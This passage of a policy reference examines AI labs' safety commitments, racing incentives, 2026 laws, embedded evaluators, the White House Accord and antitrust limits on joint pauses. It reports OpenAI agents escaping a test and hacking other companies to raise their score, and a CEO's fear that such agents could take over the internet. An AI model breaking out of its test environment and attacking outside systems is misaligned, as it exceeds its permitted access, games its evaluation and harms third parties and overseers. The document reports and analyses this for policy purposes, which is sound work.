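The old promise was also conditional, as Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply, since the 2024 exception already allowed it to match careless rivals. The new policy changed what Anthropic must do when it is unsure about its rivals. If it thought they were 60% likely to have good safeguards but could not find out, the old policy would have required it to keep its own safeguards because it had no proof of carelessness, whereas the new one would not require it to delay because it has no strong evidence of care. Labs often know little about each other's unreleased models, so this kind of uncertainty may be the usual case.

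The new condition is also hard to meet, since a single careless developer at the frontier releases Anthropic from its promise. The promise to pause applies only while Anthropic is ahead, and pausing shrinks that lead, so a lab six months ahead could pause for perhaps five months.

### Conditions for cooperation

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other to cooperate, they have more to gain when everyone is careful, they lose less by being careful alone, they gain less by racing alone, and they would be worse off if everyone raced.

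The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the assurance game at the start of this reference, where being careful was the better choice only if a firm was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful too. Changing any one of the payoffs by half a point in favor of care lowers that threshold to one half. For example, if being careful alone earns 1.5 instead of 1, care earns an average of 1.5 + 1.5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. Speed still earns 2 + 0.5*p*, so care is better once *p* passes 0.5.

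Governments and labs can encourage caution in ways other than asking for promises. A customer that buys only from careful labs increases what a lab earns by being careful when its rivals are not, and a fine reduces what a lab earns by racing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended joint safety research, more outside oversight, rewards for high standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs about what rivals intend. If two labs each privately want to slow down but wrongly think the other does not, accurate information about each other's intentions may be enough for both to do so.

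### A race in which cheats pay

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can sign a safety agreement and face punishment for breaking it. Two developers race to complete about *W* = 100 steps for a prize of *B* = 10,000. Each round, they also share market income of *b* = 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost of *c* = 1 a round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s* = 1.5, but if it wins, it has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned to a disaster.

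If *p* is 50%, the model gives these average payoffs per round.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer unsafe** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, which is worth 50 a round to each. Each also earns 2 from the market and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer competing with a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. Market income of 2.4 brings this to 152.4, but the risk of disaster halves it to 76.2. A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

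At a 70% chance of disaster, the labs' choice becomes an assurance game, in which each lab does better by choosing safety if its rival does. Racing against a safe rival has a payoff of only 45.7, compared with 51 for joining it in safety. But a safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one, so a lab should choose safety only if it is at least about 81% sure that its rival will too.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. With no agreement or penalty, the developers mostly end up racing when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. They would earn more if they all acted safely whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or about 33%, so racing leaves them worse off between those two figures.

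The model then lets each pair agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. Each developer follows one of five strategies:

- Sign, keep the promise and punish a partner who breaks it, but race against anyone who refuses to sign.
- Do the same but leave the punishing to others.
- Sign, then race anyway.
- Refuse to sign, and race.
- Refuse to sign, but be safe.

Without a penalty for breaking it, the agreement only makes cheating easier. At a 50% risk, a developer that signs the agreement but races anyway earns 76.2 if its partner keeps the agreement, while two developers that both keep it earn 51 each. Other developers copy the cheater until all of them sign and race, and each then earns 38.5.

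The penalty reduces a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest partner by only 0.3, it still moves at 0.7 and wins. Under these conditions, developers that sign, keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate where the risk is moderate. If punishing slows the honest partner by 1, it stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution punished cheats without slowing the honest partner.

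A developer can avoid the penalty by not signing, but this doesn't help it much, because signatories race against anyone who refuses. It then earns 38.5, less than the 51 it could have earned by signing and keeping its word. This is a good argument for the labs' exceptions for careless rivals, which also prevent a holdout from gaining the advantage of racing alone. But the arrangement also includes a way to slow down a rival that signed and cheated, and no lab has one.

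A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), compared this with punishing all unsafe development. The blanket penalty also reduced racing, but it discouraged quick development where the risk was low and racing was the better outcome in the model. That conclusion depends on counting only the developers' earnings. At a 20% risk, two racing developers earn 61.6 each and two safe ones earn 51, so racing counts as better. People outside the industry, who would be harmed by a disaster but would not share the prize, might well prefer the blanket penalty.

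### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the sixteen companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

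The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal agreements to share non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. A company may guard its weights well and not disclose how. But at least one company publicly met each of the three security criteria, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

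The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. In the chemical industry, by contrast, researchers found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than outsiders. The Forum's members were also among the first to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better. The study has no scores from before the companies signed, so it cannot show that the promises changed what the companies did.

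The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades the labs on a wider range of safety practices. In its December 2025 index, no company earned better than a C+ overall, and the labs were weakest on plans for controlling very advanced systems.

Missed deadlines are the easiest breaches to spot. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August. Anthropic reports, on a page last updated in May 2026, that it finished a set of tests three days late in 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

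That was a small lapse, honestly reported, but a company that sets its own rules can also change them. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the dangers in question did not depend on such people. In early February 2026 it reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

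Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced what the company built. The company says it developed filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons to meet its own rules. This is plausible, because a launch date gives staff a reason to finish safeguards they might otherwise keep postponing.

Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than checking a date. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment (aims their developers did not intend) that affected all their behaviour and went unnoticed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not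 yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted none of it. By November the terms were better. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared much more unpublished data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning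 threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had published a harsher review of Anthropic's February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

These reviews improve on Responsible Care, whose members at first assessed themselves, but the reviewers had no clear standard to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of auditing the labs, because they do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Responsible Care's outside auditors, who checked procedures rather than pollution, had a similar problem.

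### From promise to legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

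The law makes a lab's own promises enforceable but sets no minimum for most of them. A lab can therefore reduce its risk of punishment by promising less, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic publishes a separate document to comply with such laws, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable.

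The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A lab just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in less than a day. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a lab, fines would outweigh the gain only if the lab committed more than fifty violations and was fined the maximum for each.

SB 53 also did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or a risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. Industry lobbying had weakened the bill before it passed, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats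 New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). OpenAI had opposed the bill but asked for a stronger version after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general still opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

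New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, do not apply until January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

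The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the models' risks to society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 details how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that sell in Europe must still follow the Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped, although each company again proposes its own test of what is acceptable.

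Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large lab the maximum fine is about eleven days' revenue, enough to outweigh many of the gains from skimping on safety. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which could cost a lab far more.

### Which promises coordinate and which bind

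A promise can coordinate companies if each prefers to keep it when the others do, and if they can all see who is keeping it. It binds a company if the company would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The labs' promises can be sorted by these tests.

| Promise | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated pictures and sound | Coordinates | A shared standard is more useful the more companies adopt it |
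| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Coordinates | Everyone had the same date, and outsiders could see who missed it |
| Follow a published framework | Binds weakly in California | The state can impose a fine, but a small one, and labs can rewrite the framework |
| Reduce serious risks, under the EU's AI Act | Binds | The Commission can impose large fines and restrict sales |
| Protect model weights, under the White House commitments | Neither | Security is expensive and outsiders cannot easily check it |
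| Hold back a model whose risk is intolerable, under the Seoul commitments | Neither | Each company sets its own limit |
| Match competitors' safety, under Anthropic's 2026 policy | Neither so far | Every leading rival must qualify, and Anthropic judges the evidence |

The record on labelling supports this way of sorting the pledges. Eight of the White House signatories made models that produce pictures or sound, and they averaged 84% on the labelling promise, higher than the companies scored on any other promise. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the same standards body, and a company gains little by inventing its own label.

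Anthropic's promise to match its competitors could move into the first group if outsiders could verify each lab's safeguards. METR's reviews are a start, but they cover only one company's reports, and Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its leading rivals before the promise takes effect.

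## AI labs' calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

AI labs have few ways to check one another's safeguards. Between June and November 2026, leading figures at several labs called for better ways to do so and for limits on how fast they all build more powerful models. They use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development. The labs also took some steps alone, but these were smaller than the ones they wanted imposed on everyone.

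### A pledge, a letter and two essays

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4. By then, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and the length of task that AI models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Anthropic warned that people might lose control of AI systems that could build their own successors. It wrote that it expected it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

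This pledge is conditional, like the clothing brands' 2012 plan for Bangladesh, which required four signatures, but its conditions are much harder to meet. Anthropic needs verification systems that do not yet exist and the cooperation of well-funded labs in several countries, and even then it only "expects" to slow down. It acknowledged that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but did not propose any.

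Anthropic also said it would not rely on promises because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued while others paused might take the lead. This describes a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score. Other labs reported similar but less serious incidents. Later that month, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace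 the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asked for the means to slow down and did not commit its signatories to doing so. But it could help in an assurance game, where each lab needs to know what the others want. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Employees do not set their companies' policies, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the letter closer to company policy by saying that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He said he had also told White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

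In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Amodei's two reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

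Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
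3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and on September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In June, Scientific American had quoted the prediction that "Elon Musk would never slow down". That prediction was about what Musk would do, so his support for a joint slowdown does not disprove it.

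In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

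### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of these rules itself.

| | What Amodei wants for every frontier lab | What Anthropic did alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | A legal requirement to embed them | Gave six staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access |
| **Wait before a new model helps build the next** | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | 14 days, as an experiment |
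| **Slower training** | Government power to block risky training | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

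He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that was three months ahead would lose almost half its lead. The length of task that models can complete would grow by about 27% in six weeks if it kept doubling every four months. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started training. A lab might have postponed the work anyway because its chips or data were not ready.

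The 14-day wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". It is a minor burden now because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each model takes 90 days to build, the wait makes the cycle about 16% longer, but it would double the cycle if AI eventually cut the building time to 14 days.

A fixed wait also limits how many times a year each new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow about 26, which is not much of a limit. Amodei described the measure as a small first step.

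### OpenAI's pause and the autumn's releases

OpenAI also slowed down after its agents hacked other companies, an incident that Altman said had forced it to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause, covering parts of OpenAI's frontier model development, and neither Axios report gives its length or cost. A pause after an accident is weaker evidence of restraint than one planned in advance, because a company has to find out what went wrong before it can safely continue.

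OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on September 29 OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI act more independently. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking.

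Other labs kept releasing models too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, five days after saying it would be good to have the option of a pause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and a few days later Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks.

These releases show that the calls for restraint had not yet visibly slowed the flow of products to customers. They don't prove that the labs were insincere, just as Microsoft's pitches to the DEA didn't prove that its call for regulation was insincere. Delays in training also take months to affect releases, so the effects of Anthropic's may not be visible until 2027.

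Altman also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might spare the company some shareholder pressure, but it does not slow AI development. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei put embedded evaluators first because labs cannot rely on an agreement to slow down if they cannot detect cheating. Suppose two labs agree to pause for 12 months, with the monthly payoffs in the first two-firm table. If both keep their word, each earns 3 a month, or 36 in total. A lab that secretly carries on earns 4 a month until the other finds out, and then both race and earn 2 a month. If detection takes three months, the cheating lab earns 30 in total, but if it takes nine, it earns 42.

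A lab therefore gains from cheating only if it stays secret for more than six months, so quick detection could sustain the agreement even without a fine. But if the secret work gives the lab a lasting lead worth 10, it gains from cheating after just over a month of secrecy. Evaluators who visit once or twice a year would then catch it too late, while those based on site might notice in time.

In October Anthropic announced access for six METR staff, whom it compared to resident bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

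In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, testing and the models OpenAI's own staff use, but only within agreed limits. Transluce, another research group, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

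The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI denies Apollo access to something important, readers should at least be able to learn that it did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker promise it made two and a half weeks after Altman's. If OpenAI now considers itself bound only by the Accord, a joint pledge has given it an excuse to do less than it had promised alone. However, the agreements are only a first phase, and OpenAI may widen the access later.

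Even evaluators with full access can only report what they find. INPO's warnings alone, for example, did not close Peach Bottom. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if labs give evaluators too little access or if the evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

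1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover biological, chemical and hacking risks, including models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
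4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei had asked for a slowdown two weeks earlier, but the agreement he signed was closer to a plan for better supervision. He told reporters it was only "a start".

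The Accord created no new regulatory requirements and set no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. An AI company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, which may be reluctant to publicise bad news, whereas the factory inspector in Bangladesh had to publish every report. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

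The Accord has a narrower membership than the 2023 White House commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed the commitments but not the Accord, and no Chinese company signed the Accord. Meta signed it, although it had refused to sign the European code of practice. The code covers matters already set out in European law, so the Accord was probably less demanding to sign.

The Accord later gained deadlines. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).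 Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The Accord's dates make it easier for the companies to coordinate, because anyone can see which company has no auditor in January. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. During that month, an auditor could learn how a lab works but could not yet judge whether its controls meet the standards.

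### What the public wants

In a poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

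Public opinion alone doesn't penalise a lab for going fast, just as shoppers who disapproved of cages still bought the cheapest eggs. Voters have put more direct pressure on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states on November 3. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

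Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A lab could meet these objections by building elsewhere or paying for its own power, without slowing its AI development. If enough places refused new data centres, a shortage of computing power might slow the whole industry, but it would most hurt the labs with the fewest existing data centres, however careful they were.

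The public is therefore pressing the industry, but not yet over the pace of the labs' work. This may change as the midterm elections shift the balance of power in Washington, where Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions. The cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television only after regulators had threatened to ban their advertisements. The labs, by contrast, asked for a slowdown while the federal government was still resisting binding rules, so fear of an imminent American law explains their behaviour less well than it explains the cigarette companies'.

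### China and the American lead

Bessent gave the administration's main objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He thought that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

Amodei replies that the United States can slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, and he supports three bills intended to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

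That seems right for a six-week delay, but it is much less certain for the year or two that Amodei would like to gain. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best Chinese model anyone can download was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. The true gap may be larger, because American labs have stronger models they have not released. But if it is three months and China does not slow down, American labs that lost a year would end up nine months behind. A longer slowdown therefore depends on chip restrictions working very well or on China agreeing to slow down too.

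An agreement between the US and China looks distant. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal in early October, despite progress at a summit with President Xi. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help after an accident, but it would not let either country verify that the other had slowed down.

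### Is Anthropic asking for its own rules?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little and its competitors more, much as compulsory testing of face recognition would have suited Microsoft. Small labs might also find audits harder to afford.

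Other parts of the plan fit the accusation less well. A mandatory wait before using a much stronger model mainly burdens the lab that is ahead, and in mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first. A company that wanted a federal law to protect itself would probably also want that law to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits. But Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability. The companies' lobbying will be better evidence of what they want than their essays are.

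Some doubted Anthropic's motives from the start. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June statement came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises its power. But the chief scientists of competing labs signed the July letter too, and they had little reason to help Anthropic sell its shares.

### Why not simply slow down?

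Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he thought the company was trying its best.

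Anthropic answers that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it mainly changes which lab is in front. This is a fair argument against stopping alone for a year, but a weaker one against smaller sacrifices, as Anthropic's own six-week delay shows. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so the disagreement with Coxon is partly about how dangerous AI is.

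A company may also see a 10% risk very differently from everyone else. In the race model by Han and colleagues, which counts only the developers' earnings, that risk would not justify a slowdown, but Hubinger was talking about a risk to everyone's lives.

Other critics think Amodei's plan asks for too little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argued that the June statement understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices. He considers even those practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks the strategy encourages competitors to build superintelligence faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but maintains that a leading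 company has more influence over the others. He concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in front.

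## Whether competing AI labs may lawfully agree to slow down

The second step of Amodei's plan, an agreement among the labs to limit their rate of progress, may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A lab may slow down on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to do so may violate this law. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already made such an agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

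### Agreements that courts condemn outright

American courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case under the rule of reason, as in the egg producers' trial. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without hearing the companies' reasons.

A joint pause looks like a restriction on output, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

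A hypothetical example shows why courts are suspicious of such agreements. Three labs each take in $20 billion a year and spend $8 billion of it on training the next model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other two. If all three agree to skip a year of training, each saves $8 billion and keeps its customers, who continue to pay the same price for an older model. The labs make this extra profit whether or not the next model would have been dangerous.

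The labs can also find a little support in the *NCAA* case. The NCAA runs American college sports, and the Court accepted that teams cannot play one another without agreeing on matters such as the size of the field. It therefore weighed the NCAA's limits on televised football games instead of condemning them automatically, though it still struck them down. But a lab can build and sell a model without its competitors' agreement, so it would have to argue that nobody can do so safely without such an agreement.

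The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the society claimed that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results, so companies cannot excuse an agreement by arguing that competition is too dangerous for their industry. The egg producers' welfare standard did not excuse their limit on cage space either.

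Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. The second reason is weaker, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A judge would accept the first only if convinced that the danger is real, which the labs' own experts still dispute.

### Three designs for a pause

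In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. Other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes only after somebody has investigated the danger and the models meet safety thresholds. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit.

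In the loosest design, the labs promise nothing and pause only because the public expects them to. This carries little antitrust risk, because a Section 1 case requires an agreement, and courts have refused to find one merely because competitors watch each other and behave alike. Anthropic's six-week training delay was lawful for the same reason. But public pressure alone has a poor record. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months, but no lab paused.

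A shared auditor would make the scheme firmer. Each lab would sign its own contract with the same auditor, who would test every lab's models and tell all the labs when one failed. The labs would promise the auditor, rather than each other, to pause when that happened. Felstead considers this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and applies fixed tests without discretion. But if Lab A's model failed a hacking test, Lab B would have to stop work on its own similar models. A court might well see that as a joint limit on output, even though the labs had no contract with each other.

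The labs could also sign a contract directly with one another that commits them to outside tests, warnings and pauses. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn such a contract outright.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AI with broadly human-level abilities before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to accept its help, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead doubts that OpenAI will have to keep this promise, because the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or when they are close enough.

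### A reliable promise is also evidence

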